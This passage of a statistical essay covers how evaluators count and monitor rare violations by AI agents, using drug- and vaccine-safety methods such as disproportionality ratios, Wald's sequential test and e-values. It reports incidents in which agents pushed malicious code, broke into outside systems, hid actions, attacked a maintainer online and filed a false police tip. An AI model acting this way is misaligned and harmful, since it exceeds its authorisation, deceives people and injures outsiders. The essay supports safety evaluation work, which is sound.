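| Overall rate | 1.9 in 1,000 | 9.1 in 1,000 |

Model B's overall rate is 4.8 times as high only because it did more hacking. Calculating the expected count separately for each kind of task and adding the results corrects for this. For Model B, that gives 1 + 90 = 91 expected violations, the same as the number observed.

Faulty prompts and differences in run length may have confounded AISI's July test. The test used two simulated networks, and some agents on the harder one received the prompt written for the other, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. If Mythos 5 had a larger share of those runs, the faulty prompts might explain part of its excess violations. A model that keeps trying for longer also has more chances to commit a violation. Chaos Labs counts 212,840 messages in the 122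 runs, an average of about 1,745 per run.

Evaluators can avoid most confounding by giving every model the same tasks in the same conditions. To compare settings, they can change one thing at a time. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to submit malicious code to a real project, and simulated the internet's responses. They made 16 edits to its summary of earlier work to indicate that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. The added section probably caused the drop, since nothing else had changed.

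Drug-safety analysts try several comparison groups to see whether a result holds. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* studied a pair of drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Reports of pneumonia were 1.50 times as common as the two drugs' separate effects would predict, with a 95% interval of 1.06 to 2.12. The ratio rose to 3.59 when the comparison group was myeloma reports. It fell to 1.43, with an interval that included 1, when the comparison group had relapsed disease. The excess may be real, but its size depends heavily on who is in the comparison group.

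### What public incident collections can support

Disproportionality measures are more useful for public collections of AI incidents, which lack denominators, as drug reports do. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 cases that came from public documents, 21 were from Anthropic's system cards (reports published with new models) and three were from an OpenAI blog post. Comparing these counts would make Anthropic's models look seven times worse than OpenAI's, but the difference may exist only because Anthropic published more cases.

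A disproportionality measure avoids part of this problem by comparing the kinds of incident instead of the totals. An analyst could test whether deception makes up a larger share of one model's incidents than of another's. The result would not depend directly on how many incidents each company published, but it would still depend on which ones. Another 18 of METR's cases came from its own evaluations, where staff found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept those they considered most interesting. If staff found deceptive cases more interesting, the collection will contain too many of them.

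The collection does show that certain behaviours occur. In 25 cases the agent exceeded its authority and took steps to hide something, and in five of those its deception could have fooled a user who looked more closely. METR notes that no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But cases in which an agent erased the evidence would be the least likely to enter such a collection.

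A much larger collection comes from Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*. They searched the social network X for posts about "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or users want. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction to stop. The search covered October 2025 to March 2026 and narrowed the posts in stages:

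| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms and had an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first screening by a language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that a second model scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

Dividing 698 by any of the other numbers gives a share of posts, which doesn't measure how often agents scheme. The total also depends on the threshold. 516 of the incidents scored exactly 5, so requiring a score of at least 6 would have left 182.

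The trend is more informative. Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and general complaints about AI rose 1.3-fold. The last month had nearly three times as many incidents as the roughly 111 there would have been if incidents had grown only as fast as the screened posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the excess could reflect worse behaviour, greater use of agents or more attention to good evidence. If the use of agents also grew 4.9-fold, the rate per run may not have changed.

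Such a collection is useful for finding individual cases worth investigating. In the highest-scoring incident, a volunteer maintainer rejected an agent's code, and the agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking the maintainer. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not explicitly tell it to do anything like this. One confirmed case like this is enough to justify a test in which an evaluator can count the runs.

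Publicity can distort even the proportions in a public collection. Suppose a collection contains 100 reports about Model X, of which 10 concern deception and 20 concern deleted files. Another 900 reports concern other models, with 45 about deception and 180 about deleted files. The PRR for Model X is 2 for deception and 1 for deleted files. Then a story about Model X deleting someone's photographs spreads widely, and users send in 400 more reports of deleted files:

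| | PRR before the story | PRR after the story |
|---|---|---|
| Model X and deleted files | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Model X and deception | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The publicity has created a signal for deleted files, although Model X may be deleting files no more often than before. It has also hidden the signal for deception, because the extra reports make deception a smaller share of the total. This effect is called masking. Recalculating without any reports of deleted files restores the PRR for deception to 2.

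If the 400 new reports all described the same incident, removing duplicates would solve both problems. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged 895 posts into 698 incidents and checked 14 viral ones by hand. Duplicate reports are also a problem in drug databases, and Norén (2005) worked on a statistical model for finding them in the WHO's database.

Mandatory reporting would reduce the influence of social media on incident counts but would distort them in other ways. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or ambiguous rules may discourage reporting or fill a system with inconsistent data. A company that interprets such rules strictly would report more incidents than a competitor with the same incident rate.

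### Screening many combinations

Shrinkage also helps an evaluator who has run counts but wants to search many small groups of runs. Seven models, four kinds of task and five tools make 140 combinations. If none is truly worse than the rest, testing each at the 5% level will produce about 7 false signals on average, and the chance of at least one is about 99.9% if the tests are independent.

The simplest protection against false positives is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. To count as significant, each of the 140 combinations would need a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference) below 0.05/140, or 0.00036. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it will miss many real differences.

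The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false signals so that it misses fewer real ones. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 1 × 0.05/140, the second with 2 × 0.05/140, and so on. The largest p-value that falls below its limit counts as a signal, and so do all the smaller ones. On average, at most 5% of the signals will be false if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002, and the rest are far above their limits. Bonferroni flags only the first, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first three.

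An evaluator who picks out the worst model after seeing the results needs a similar correction. Any of the seven models AISI tested might have stood out, so the correction multiplies the p-value of 0.03% from Fisher's test by seven, giving about 0.2%. Multiple testing is therefore a much smaller problem for AISI's comparison than the links between runs.

For the search itself, the evaluator can use the IC with expected counts based on runs. Suppose a developer finds 50 violations in 100,000 runs, an average of 1 in 2,000:

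| Runs in the combination | Expected violations | Observed violations | Raw ratio | Shrunken ratio | Lower limit of the IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 8,000 | 4 | 14 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Ranking by the raw ratio would put the first combination at the top, although it has only one violation. The shrunken ratio correctly ranks the second one higher.

The developer should then test the second combination on new runs, because a combination that stood out among 140 probably did so partly by luck. If the combination were average, another 8,000 runs would contain about 4 violations, and the chance of nine or more would be only about 2%. If its true rate is 3.2 times the average, that chance is about 90%.

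A model may also be risky only in a particular setting. Drug-safety analysts face a similar problem when two drugs are riskier together than their separate risks suggest. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* describes a shrinkage measure for this, called Ω. For rare events, the expected rate for the pair is roughly the sum of the two separate rates minus the background rate. Suppose other models commit violations in 1 in 1,000 ordinary runs and 5 in 1,000 runs on live servers, and Model X commits them in 2 in 1,000 ordinary runs. We would then expect about 2 + 5 − 1 = 6 violations in 1,000 server runs with Model X. If there are 20, adding 0.5 to both counts gives a shrunken ratio of 20.5/6.5, or about 3.2, so live servers seem to be especially risky for this model.

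### How well the measures find known harms

*Performance of Pharmacovigilance Signal-Detection Algorithms* (Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues, 2013) tested the main measures on reports to the FDA, using a reference set of drug-reaction pairs, some known to be linked and others believed to be unrelated. The measures distinguished the two groups reasonably well, although some reactions were much easier to detect than others. Methods that adjusted for confounding and masking did best.

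One such method is regression, which estimates the effect of each drug while adjusting for the other drugs in the same report. Caster, Norén and colleagues (2010), in *Large‐scale regression‐based pattern discovery*, tried it on the WHO's database. It removed some false signals and found some established harms earlier than a measure based on two-by-two tables, but found others later. They recommended using both methods.

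Simulations suggest that shrinkage helps most when there are few reports. *A simulation-based comparison of drug-drug interaction signal detection methods* simulated pairs of drugs that did not interact. With an average of 1.5 reports per pair, the PRR gave a false signal 8.6% of the time and Ω only 0.6%. With about 51, neither gave any. But in one scenario where each drug raised the risk on its own, both gave false signals in 18% to 19% of cases, so shrinkage does not protect against every kind of error.

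The choice of measure can also change which combinations an analyst investigates. *Verification of the “Upward Variation in the Reporting Odds Ratio Scores”* applied several measures to 3,924 drug pairs reported with Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. One measure flagged 637 pairs and another flagged 2,112. Trying several measures and keeping the most striking result would add to the multiple-testing problem, so the test plan should also name the measure and its threshold.

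## Checking the rate repeatedly as runs accumulate

When an agent is in daily use, new runs keep arriving, and its developer will want to check each week whether the violation rate has risen. The tests and bounds described so far assume that the evaluator chose the number of runs in advance and looked at the result once. Checking repeatedly with the same thresholds makes errors more likely.

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives figures for a trial of two equally good treatments. Researchers test the accumulating data at regular intervals, and any result that is significant at the 5% level counts as a finding:

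| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Ten separate trials would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Checking one trial ten times is less likely to produce one, because each check reuses the data from the earlier ones. But the chance of a false alarm keeps rising towards 100% with more checks, so a team that tests its agent every day for years will probably see a "significant" increase even if nothing has changed.

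The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold at every look. In 1974, the statistician Klim McPherson gave doctors a short table of such thresholds. For ten looks, his threshold is 1.07% each time, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). McPherson wanted researchers to fix the number and timing of looks in the trial's protocol. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets made this more flexible with alpha spending, in which researchers decide in advance how quickly to use up the 5% and can then look when they like.

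Upper bounds have the same problem. Suppose the hypothetical developer wants to show that its agent's rate is below 1 in 10,000, and plans 30,000 runs with no violations. If one violation appears, the developer extends the test to 47,400 runs, where the fixed-sample bound for one violation meets the target. If a second appears, the developer extends it to 63,000, and if a third appears, to 77,500. Each bound would be correct if the developer had fixed that number of runs in advance. But if the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of passing at any of the four stages is about 11%, not 5%.

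Starting again after each violation is worse. A developer that discards its earlier runs and waits for 30,000 clean ones in a row will eventually get them. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, this would take about 190,000 runs on average, and the developer could then report a bound of 1 in 10,000 however many violations the discarded runs contained.

Repeated checking is harmless only while the record is clean. Until the first violation, the developer can look as often as it likes and report an upper bound of 3/n after n runs. That bound is lower than the true rate p only if the first violation takes more than 3/p runs to appear, which happens 5% of the time. Repeated checking becomes a problem after the first violation, because the earlier bounds have already used the whole 5% allowance for error.

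### Wald's test, step by step

The mathematician Abraham Wald designed a test for data that arrive one item at a time. The evaluator chooses an acceptable rate, such as 1 in 100,000, and a worrying rate, such as 1 in 10,000. The evaluator also chooses a tolerable chance of each kind of error, such as 5% for a false alarm and 10% for clearing an agent that has the worrying rate.

After every run, the evaluator asks how much more probable the data are at the worrying rate than at the acceptable one. A violation is ten times as probable at the worrying rate. A clean run is very slightly less probable. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a running score:

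violation: add ln(10) = 2.30

clean run: add ln(0.9999/0.99999) = −0.00009

The thresholds come from the two error rates. The test should raise the alarm 90% of the time at the worrying rate and 5% of the time at the acceptable one, so it raises the alarm when the data are 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as probable at the worrying rate as at the acceptable one. The score is the natural logarithm of this ratio, so the upper threshold is 2.89. The test clears the agent when the ratio falls to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, which is a score of −2.25. The evaluator keeps collecting runs while the score is between the two thresholds.

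One violation is never enough for an alarm, since it adds only 2.30. Two violations add 4.61, and the score is still above 2.89 if the second arrives within about 19,000 runs. The other limits follow from the same arithmetic:

| Violations so far | Alarm if the latest one arrived within | Agent cleared after a total of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 25,000 runs |
| 1 | – | 50,600 runs |
| 2 | 19,000 runs | 76,200 runs |
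| 3 | 44,600 runs | 101,800 runs |
| 4 | 70,200 runs | 127,300 runs |

On average, the test ends after about 32,000 runs if the true rate is acceptable and about 22,000 if it is worrying. A test of fixed size with the same error limits would need about 53,000 runs and allow up to two violations. Wald's thresholds are slightly cautious here. Each violation raises the score by 2.30, so the score usually jumps well past 2.89, and the actual false-alarm rate is a little over 2%.

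The test does not estimate the rate. If the true rate is about 4 in 100,000, the score drifts neither up nor down, and the test could end either way. The test also assumes that the runs are independent. Two violations caused by one badly built exercise would raise the alarm even if the agent behaved well everywhere else, so the evaluator should count at most one violation per task or per chain of linked runs. If reviewers find only 60% of violations, the evaluator must multiply both rates in the calculation by 0.6, and clearing an agent with no violations then takes about 42,000 runs.

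### The version used for vaccines

Wald's test requires the user to specify what rate would be worrying. When a new vaccine comes into use, nobody knows whether a side effect would double the background risk of an illness or multiply it by ten. The maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) removes the need to guess. *Framework for Implementation of Poisson MaxSPRT Technique with Variations for Vaccine Safety*, by Samiullah, Buttery and colleagues, credits MaxSPRT to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and to a 2011 paper by Martin Kulldorff and colleagues.

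At each look, the analyst compares the baseline rate with whichever higher rate fits the data best. If c events have occurred and the baseline predicts E, the best-fitting rate is c/E times the baseline, and the score is:

c × ln(c/E) − (c − E)

The score is zero whenever c is no larger than E. Choosing the best-fitting rate after seeing the data exaggerates the evidence, so the alarm threshold has to be higher. Software calculates the exact threshold for a planned length of monitoring. Monitoring ends when it reaches that length, if no alarm has sounded.

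Suppose the developer plans to monitor 100,000 runs and the baseline is 1 violation in 100,000, so one violation is expected. For that plan, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 2.85. Two violations in the first 10,000 runs, where 0.1 was expected, give a score of 2 × ln(20) − 1.9 = 4.09, which exceeds the threshold and triggers the alarm.

This version can raise the alarm after a single event if it comes early enough, in this case within about 2,200 runs. That would make many safety teams uneasy, since one event could easily be a coincidence or a coding error. Kulldorff and Silva, in *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, studied a rule that requires a minimum number of events. They found that such a rule can raise the chance of detecting a real problem and shorten the expected wait, for the same false-alarm rate. The improvement is possible because early single-event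 alarms no longer use up part of the 5%, so the later limits can be looser:

| Violation | Alarm if it arrives within (no minimum) | Alarm if it arrives within (at least two required) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2,200 runs | Never |
| Second | 19,500 runs | 25,600 runs |
| Third | 50,400 runs | 61,600 runs |
| Fourth | 90,400 runs | 100,000 runs |

If the agent's true rate were ten times the baseline, the two-event version would have a 50% chance of raising an alarm within about 17,000 runs and at least a 99% chance within 100,000. If the rate had only doubled, the chance of an alarm within 100,000 runs would be about 22%. Detecting a doubling requires much longer monitoring, for the same reason that comparing two models does.

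Vaccine researchers quickly adopted the method. *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* describes a CDC-sponsored project that applied it to a new meningococcal vaccine for adolescents, testing combined data from eight health plans every week. In a doctoral thesis on whether Britain could monitor vaccines in near real time, Leite (2018) found 31 systems that did this, mainly in the United States. About 44% used the version of MaxSPRT described here, and 24% used one that compares two groups.

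The baseline is this method's weak point. Leite found that only 75% of the studies addressed confounding, mostly by adjusting the expected rate. An agent's expected count, E, will be wrong if users gradually give it riskier work, so the developer should adjust E to the current mix of tasks. Without a trustworthy baseline, the developer can use the two-group version to compare a new model with the old one while both are in use.

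### Bounds that hold whenever the evaluator stops

MaxSPRT still requires the evaluator to plan how long to monitor, but newer methods based on e-values do not. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) suggests thinking of e-values as cousins of p-values that have useful properties because they are defined by an average.

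A betting game makes the definition easier to follow. Someone who suspects that the agent's rate is above 1 in 100,000 starts with a stake of 1. The stake grows tenfold at each violation and shrinks by 0.009% at each clean run, as in Wald's test. If the rate really is 1 in 100,000, the average multiplier per run is:

(0.00001 × 10) + (0.99999 × 0.99991) = 1

The game is then fair, so no stopping rule can make it profitable on average. By Ville's inequality, a result from the 1930s, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The evaluator can therefore check after every run, stop for any reason, resume a month later, and raise the alarm if the stake reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. A running stake of this kind is called an e-process.

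E-values from successive batches can also be multiplied together, and the product is still a valid e-value (*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, 2026). Suppose a first batch of runs gives an e-value of 4, which worries the developer enough to run a second batch, and that batch gives 6. The product is 24, which is enough for an alarm. An ordinary p-value from the combined data would be invalid, because the decision to run the second batch depended on the first result.

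To turn this into an upper bound, the evaluator bets against every possible rate and excludes each one for which the stake has reached 20. This gives a bound after each run, and the series of bounds is called a confidence sequence. With probability 95%, every bound in the series is at or above the true rate, so the evaluator can publish any of them.

The price is a wider bound. Its width depends on how the bets are placed. One simple choice spreads the bet against each rate p evenly over all the rates below it. After n clean runs the stake is (e^(np) − 1)/(np), which reaches 20 when np is 4.51. With violations, the multipliers compare with the fixed-sample ones like this:

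| Violations found | Multiplier, fixed number of runs | Multiplier, any stopping time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.51 | 50% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 6.85 | 44% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 8.85 | 41% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 10.69 | 38% |

Excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 45,100 clean runs instead of 30,000, but a developer that finds a violation can extend its test and pass at 68,500 runs, or at 88,500 if it finds a second violation. However many times the developer extends the test, the total chance of passing an agent whose rate is 1 in 10,000 stays at or below 5%. The rule of three is better if the developer knows it will test once and stop.

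A method that is guaranteed to limit false alarms can still miss real problems. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a valid e-process can have no statistical power if its alarm boundary is badly chosen. In the betting game, someone who bets on a rate of 1 in 10 when the true rate is 1 in 10,000 will lose nearly all their money during the clean runs between violations.

### Sequential tests for AI systems

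Researchers have started to apply these tests to AI systems in two ways, the first of which is auditing. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), the auditor can choose each test based on earlier results and stop at any time, while an e-process controls the false-alarm rate. This suits a search for rare violations, because a good auditor will concentrate on the tasks that have started to look risky.

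An alarm from such an audit is evidence that some of the chosen tasks have a rate above 1 in 100,000, because the betting game is fair or unfavorable to the bettor as long as every task is at or below that rate. Unlike an alarm in ordinary monitoring, it doesn't show that the average over all tasks is above that rate, since the auditor looked for the tasks with the highest rates.

The second use is to monitor a single run while it is in progress. A monitor that judges each action separately will almost certainly raise a false alarm somewhere in a long run. *E-valuator* (2025) describes a sequential test that works with any verifier, a model that scores an agent's work after each step. The test accumulates evidence across steps, so the evaluator can set one false-alarm rate for the whole run. The paper points out that calibrating the verifier, so that its scores match real probabilities, is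 not enough to control false alarms.

### How often to look, and what to do at an alarm

Checking the rate often does little harm if the test is sequential. The Sentinel Initiative's *ICPE 2018 Sequential and SequentialDesign Workshop* (2018), from the US Food and Drug Administration's drug-monitoring programme, describes a trade-off between fewer tests, which end a study sooner, and more tests, which catch a signal earlier. It also mentions "alpha wasting", the loss of power when part of the permitted false-alarm rate goes unused. This would happen if a developer set its threshold for checks after every run but checked only once a month, so the threshold should match the actual schedule.

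A busy agent should be checked often. Wald's test raises an alarm if two violations occur within 19,000 runs, and an agent that does a million runs a day completes that many in less than half an hour. If the rate had risen to 1 in 10,000 and the runs were checked only weekly, about 700 violations could occur before anyone noticed.

Some violations, such as a confirmed break-in at an outside company, are serious enough that a single case should stop a test without waiting for a statistical alarm. Anthropic responded this way to its July discoveries. It paused external hacking evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also built a classifier that monitors its evaluations for attempts to escape the test environment or unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action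 before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Sequential tests are more useful for milder violations, which will happen occasionally even with an acceptable agent. When a test triggers an alarm, the developer should first check that the flagged violations are real and not linked, and that the expected count was right for the agent's work. If so, the developer should restrict the agent's permissions or withdraw the agent while investigating.

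To get a fair estimate of the rate after an alarm, a team should use a fresh set of runs, with the number fixed in advance, instead of reporting the rate at the moment of the alarm. When Wald's test raises an alarm at the second violation, the observed rate is always at least 2 in 19,000, or about 10 in 100,000, even if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the alarm is false.

The response to an incident can also end the data series. After finding further cases in the autumn, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and will keep it off until it confirms that its monitoring works, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). An agent without internet access cannot misuse a live website, so these runs do not belong in the same denominator as the earlier ones.

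### When a new version restarts the count

A long clean history can delay the detection of a sudden change. If a developer keeps Wald's score running without ever declaring that the agent has passed, and the first 100,000 runs are clean, the score falls to −9. If a new version then commits violations ten times as often, it will take six violations to raise the alarm instead of two, because the first few only offset the negative score left by the old version's clean runs.

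The developer should therefore start a new score for each version of the model and after any major change to its instructions, tools or permissions. An upgraded monitor also needs a new score, since it will find violations that the old one missed. Frequent updates leave too little data for each score. If a new version appears every 20,000 runs, none will reach the 25,000 clean runs that Wald's test requires.

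The developer can also keep one score for the whole service, alongside the separate scores for each version. If this score is an e-process that is never reset, an alarm is evidence that at least one version exceeded the acceptable rate at some point. Several versions that each slightly exceed the acceptable rate may together trigger an alarm even if none would alone.

Another option, which engineers call a cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, resets the score to zero whenever it would become negative. A long record of clean runs then can't delay an alarm, so the chart can catch an unannounced change, such as a silent update to a website the agent uses. But a chart that runs indefinitely will eventually give false alarms. With the 2.89 threshold and an acceptable rate of 1 in 100,000, it would give one about every 670,000 runs, or more than one a day at a million runs a day. The developer would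 have to raise the threshold until false alarms were rare enough to investigate properly.

### When violations come to light late

All these methods assume that the developer learns of a violation soon after it happens. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) includes a case in which the developer did not. Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene and submitted the form, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

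Philadelphia police received the false tip on 18 July 2026. Anthropic told them it had discovered the incident 72 days later, on 28 September, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police say they heard about it on 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so investigators never saw it.

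Other delays were longer. Anthropic did not discover the January break-in until August. With delays like these, the speed of the statistical test hardly matters. Wald's alarm may need only half an hour of data, but if reviewers find the second violation 72 days late, the alarm will be just as late.

Late discovery also distorts the trend. Suppose an agent commits exactly 20 violations every month, and reviewers find 30% of them by the end of the same month, 60% by the end of the next, then 80% and 90%. At the end of September the developer would see this:

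| Month of the run | Violations that occurred | Found by the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| June | 20 | 18 |
| July | 20 | 16 |
| August | 20 | 12 |
| September | 20 | 6 |

The agent seems to have improved by two-thirds in three months, although nothing has changed. To correct for this, the developer can divide each count by the share of violations that reviewers normally find in the time elapsed, so September's count of 6 becomes 6/0.3 = 20. If the developer had found no violations for September, it would use the 30% in the rule of three as it would a reviewer's sensitivity.

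The shares have to come from older months, and these contain only the violations that someone has found by now. In July, nobody could have told from Anthropic's records of known cases that a violation could stay hidden for seven months. Faster monitoring causes the opposite error, an overestimate. If a new live monitor finds 18 of September's 20 violations at once, dividing 18 by the old share of 30% gives 60, which wrongly suggests that violations have tripled.

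Counting violations by the date of discovery is worse, because discoveries come in bursts when somebody searches. Anthropic published three sets of findings between 30 July and 9 October, but the earliest incident dated from January. These cases would look like a summer surge in violations if they were plotted by discovery date. The developer should record both dates for every violation and use the date of the run to calculate the rate.

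Leite also names delays in data as a possible obstacle to near-real-time vaccine monitoring. For agents, a simple safeguard is to compute the score only from runs whose review is complete. If the developer has logged 25,000 runs but reviewers have finished only 10,000, Wald's score is −0.9, not −2.25, and the agent has not yet passed. If violations often emerge weeks after the first review, the developer should also leave out runs from the most recent weeks, and use live monitors in the meantime to catch urgent violations.

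## From a rate in tests to a rate in use

After allowing for repeated tasks and missed violations, the hypothetical developer can put its agent's rate below 1.7 in 10,000. If the rate is the same in customers' work, that bound still allows about 170 violations in a million runs. For the most serious violations, the developer may mainly want to know whether there will be any at all. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation in N runs is:

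1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 1 − e^(−Np)

| Rate per run | In 1,000 runs | In 100,000 runs | In 1 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 in 10,000 | 16% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |

To keep the chance of at least one unsanctioned action in N runs below 5%, the probability per run, p, must be below about 0.051/N. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 58 × N test runs with no unsanctioned actions. At a million runs a day, that means 58 million such tests to cover one day of use and 21 billion to cover a year.

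If violations set off further violations, the formula overstates the chance of having any, but when they do occur, there are more of them. At an overall rate of 1 in a million, a million runs contain one violation on average. The chance of at least one is 63% if violations are independent, but about 10% if they come in groups of ten.

### Splitting the rate by situation

Many violations happen only in particular circumstances, such as an impossible task combined with an open internet connection. The evaluator can then measure two quantities separately and multiply them:

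rate = share of runs with the risky situation × share of those runs with a violation

Anthropic measured the second quantity in a simulated version of the hacking exercises behind its incidents. It counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. Out of 150 runs, apparently per model, the share was 82% for Mythos 5, 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. Sampling error is modest, with 95% ranges of 75% to 87% for Mythos 5 and 26% to 41% for Mythos 5.1. But every run started in the risky situation, so the results can't be used to estimate the first quantity, and Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in deployment.

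Suppose an agent commits a violation in 30% of runs that contain a risky situation, and that situation arises in 1 in 10,000 customer runs. The rate of violations across all customer runs is then 0.3 × 1/10,000, or 3 in 100,000. At a million runs a day, that would be 30 violations a day.

Even before the new model is released, the evaluator can estimate how often the situation arises by counting how often it came up in logs of an older model's ordinary use. Suppose reviewers find it in 10 of 100,000 customer runs, and simulations of it produce 45 violations in 150 runs. With a 2.5% chance of error allowed for each rate, the upper limits are 18.4 in 100,000 for the situation and 38% for violations within it. Their product is 7 in 100,000, hardly better than the 7.8 in 100,000 that the developer would get from finding three violations directly in 100,000 runs. If reviewers searched more logs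 and found the situation 1,000 times in 10 million runs, the bound would fall to 4 in 100,000.

The second quantity can change greatly with small details of the situation. When Anthropic reran part of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model interacted with the real company's system about 69% of the time. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. A more forceful note in the user's message reduced the rate to zero. An evaluator should therefore count situations with and without clear limits separately, in both the logs and the simulations.

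The measured rate also depends on the design of the simulation. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 0.3% of runs, about a hundredth of the 33% rate in Anthropic's scenario. The two tests counted different actions, and Anthropic used an automated auditor, a model that tries to draw out bad behaviour. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of what the model would do in a similar situation in real use.

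With several risky situations, the evaluator adds up their contributions and includes a row for everything else:

| Situation | Share of customers' runs | Violation rate within it | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible task with an open connection | 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 3 in 100,000 |
| Unclear permissions on a live server | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Everything else | Nearly all | No violations found | Up to 17 in 100,000 |

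The last row, which uses the developer's existing bound, is more than four times the other two combined. Studying known situations shows the developer what to fix but does little to lower the upper bound on the total rate.

### Measuring rates too low to count

Kaur's limit on what 100,000 clean runs can show applies to an evaluator who counts violations in whole runs of ordinary tasks. Importance sampling gets below that limit by testing risky situations much more often than they occur in use, then giving each result a weight to correct for this:

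weight = share of the situation in use / share of the situation in the test

Suppose the developer makes half of 2,000 test runs risky, although only 1 in 10,000 runs is risky in use. Each risky run has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 300 of the 1,000 risky runs contain a violation and the other 1,000 runs are clean, the estimated violation rate in use is 300 × 0.0002/2,000, or 3 in 100,000. The standard error is about 5% of that estimate. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 14 million runs for the same precision.

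This method's weakness is the 1,000 ordinary runs. Each has a weight of about 2, so a single violation among them would add 2/2,000, or 1 in 1,000, to the estimate, which is more than 30 times the original figure. Even if none of them contains a violation, the upper bound for ordinary work is still 3 in 1,000. The precise estimate of 3 in 100,000 covers only violations in the situation that the developer chose to oversample.

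An evaluator can also apply importance sampling to the model's own behaviour, by running a version trained to misbehave more often and weighting each run by the ratio of its probability under the normal version to its probability under the trained one. This can work for a short reply, but the weight of an agent's run is the product of one such ratio per step. If every ratio were 0.99, the weight after 1,000 steps would be about 0.00004, and if every ratio were 1.01, it would be about 21,000. With weights this uneven, a few runs would determine almost all of the estimate.

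Multilevel splitting suits long runs better. The evaluator divides the path to a violation into stages, saves the state of each run that reaches a stage, and starts many new runs from the saved states. In this invented example, the agent must go online, probe an outside system and then try to enter it:

| Start of the runs | Number of runs | Event | Runs that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the task | 1,000 | Agent goes online | 20, or 2% |
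| 20 saved states, 50 runs from each | 1,000 | Agent probes an outside system | 50, or 5% |
| 50 saved states, 20 runs from each | 1,000 | Agent tries to enter | 100, or 10% |

The estimated rate is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary testing would need about 10,000 runs to produce one such violation on average. This method produced 100 attempted entries from 3,000 runs, and two-thirds of those runs were shortened. The standard error is at least 28% of the estimate, and most of it comes from the first stage, where only 20 runs went online. Runs from the same saved state also tend to be similar, which increases the error.

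The saved states must be all the states that reached a stage, or a random sample of them. Anthropic's incident reruns do not meet this condition, but they can show how much luck affected an outcome. When Anthropic restarted its unreleased model from the point where it had stopped attacking a real company, the model stopped again in only about 5.5% of reruns.

Splitting also misses any violation that skips a stage. An agent that deceives someone through a permitted website might never probe an outside system, in which case the estimate above would leave out the deception. Each restart also needs the complete state of the environment, including any outside services the agent has used, so in practice those services must be simulated.

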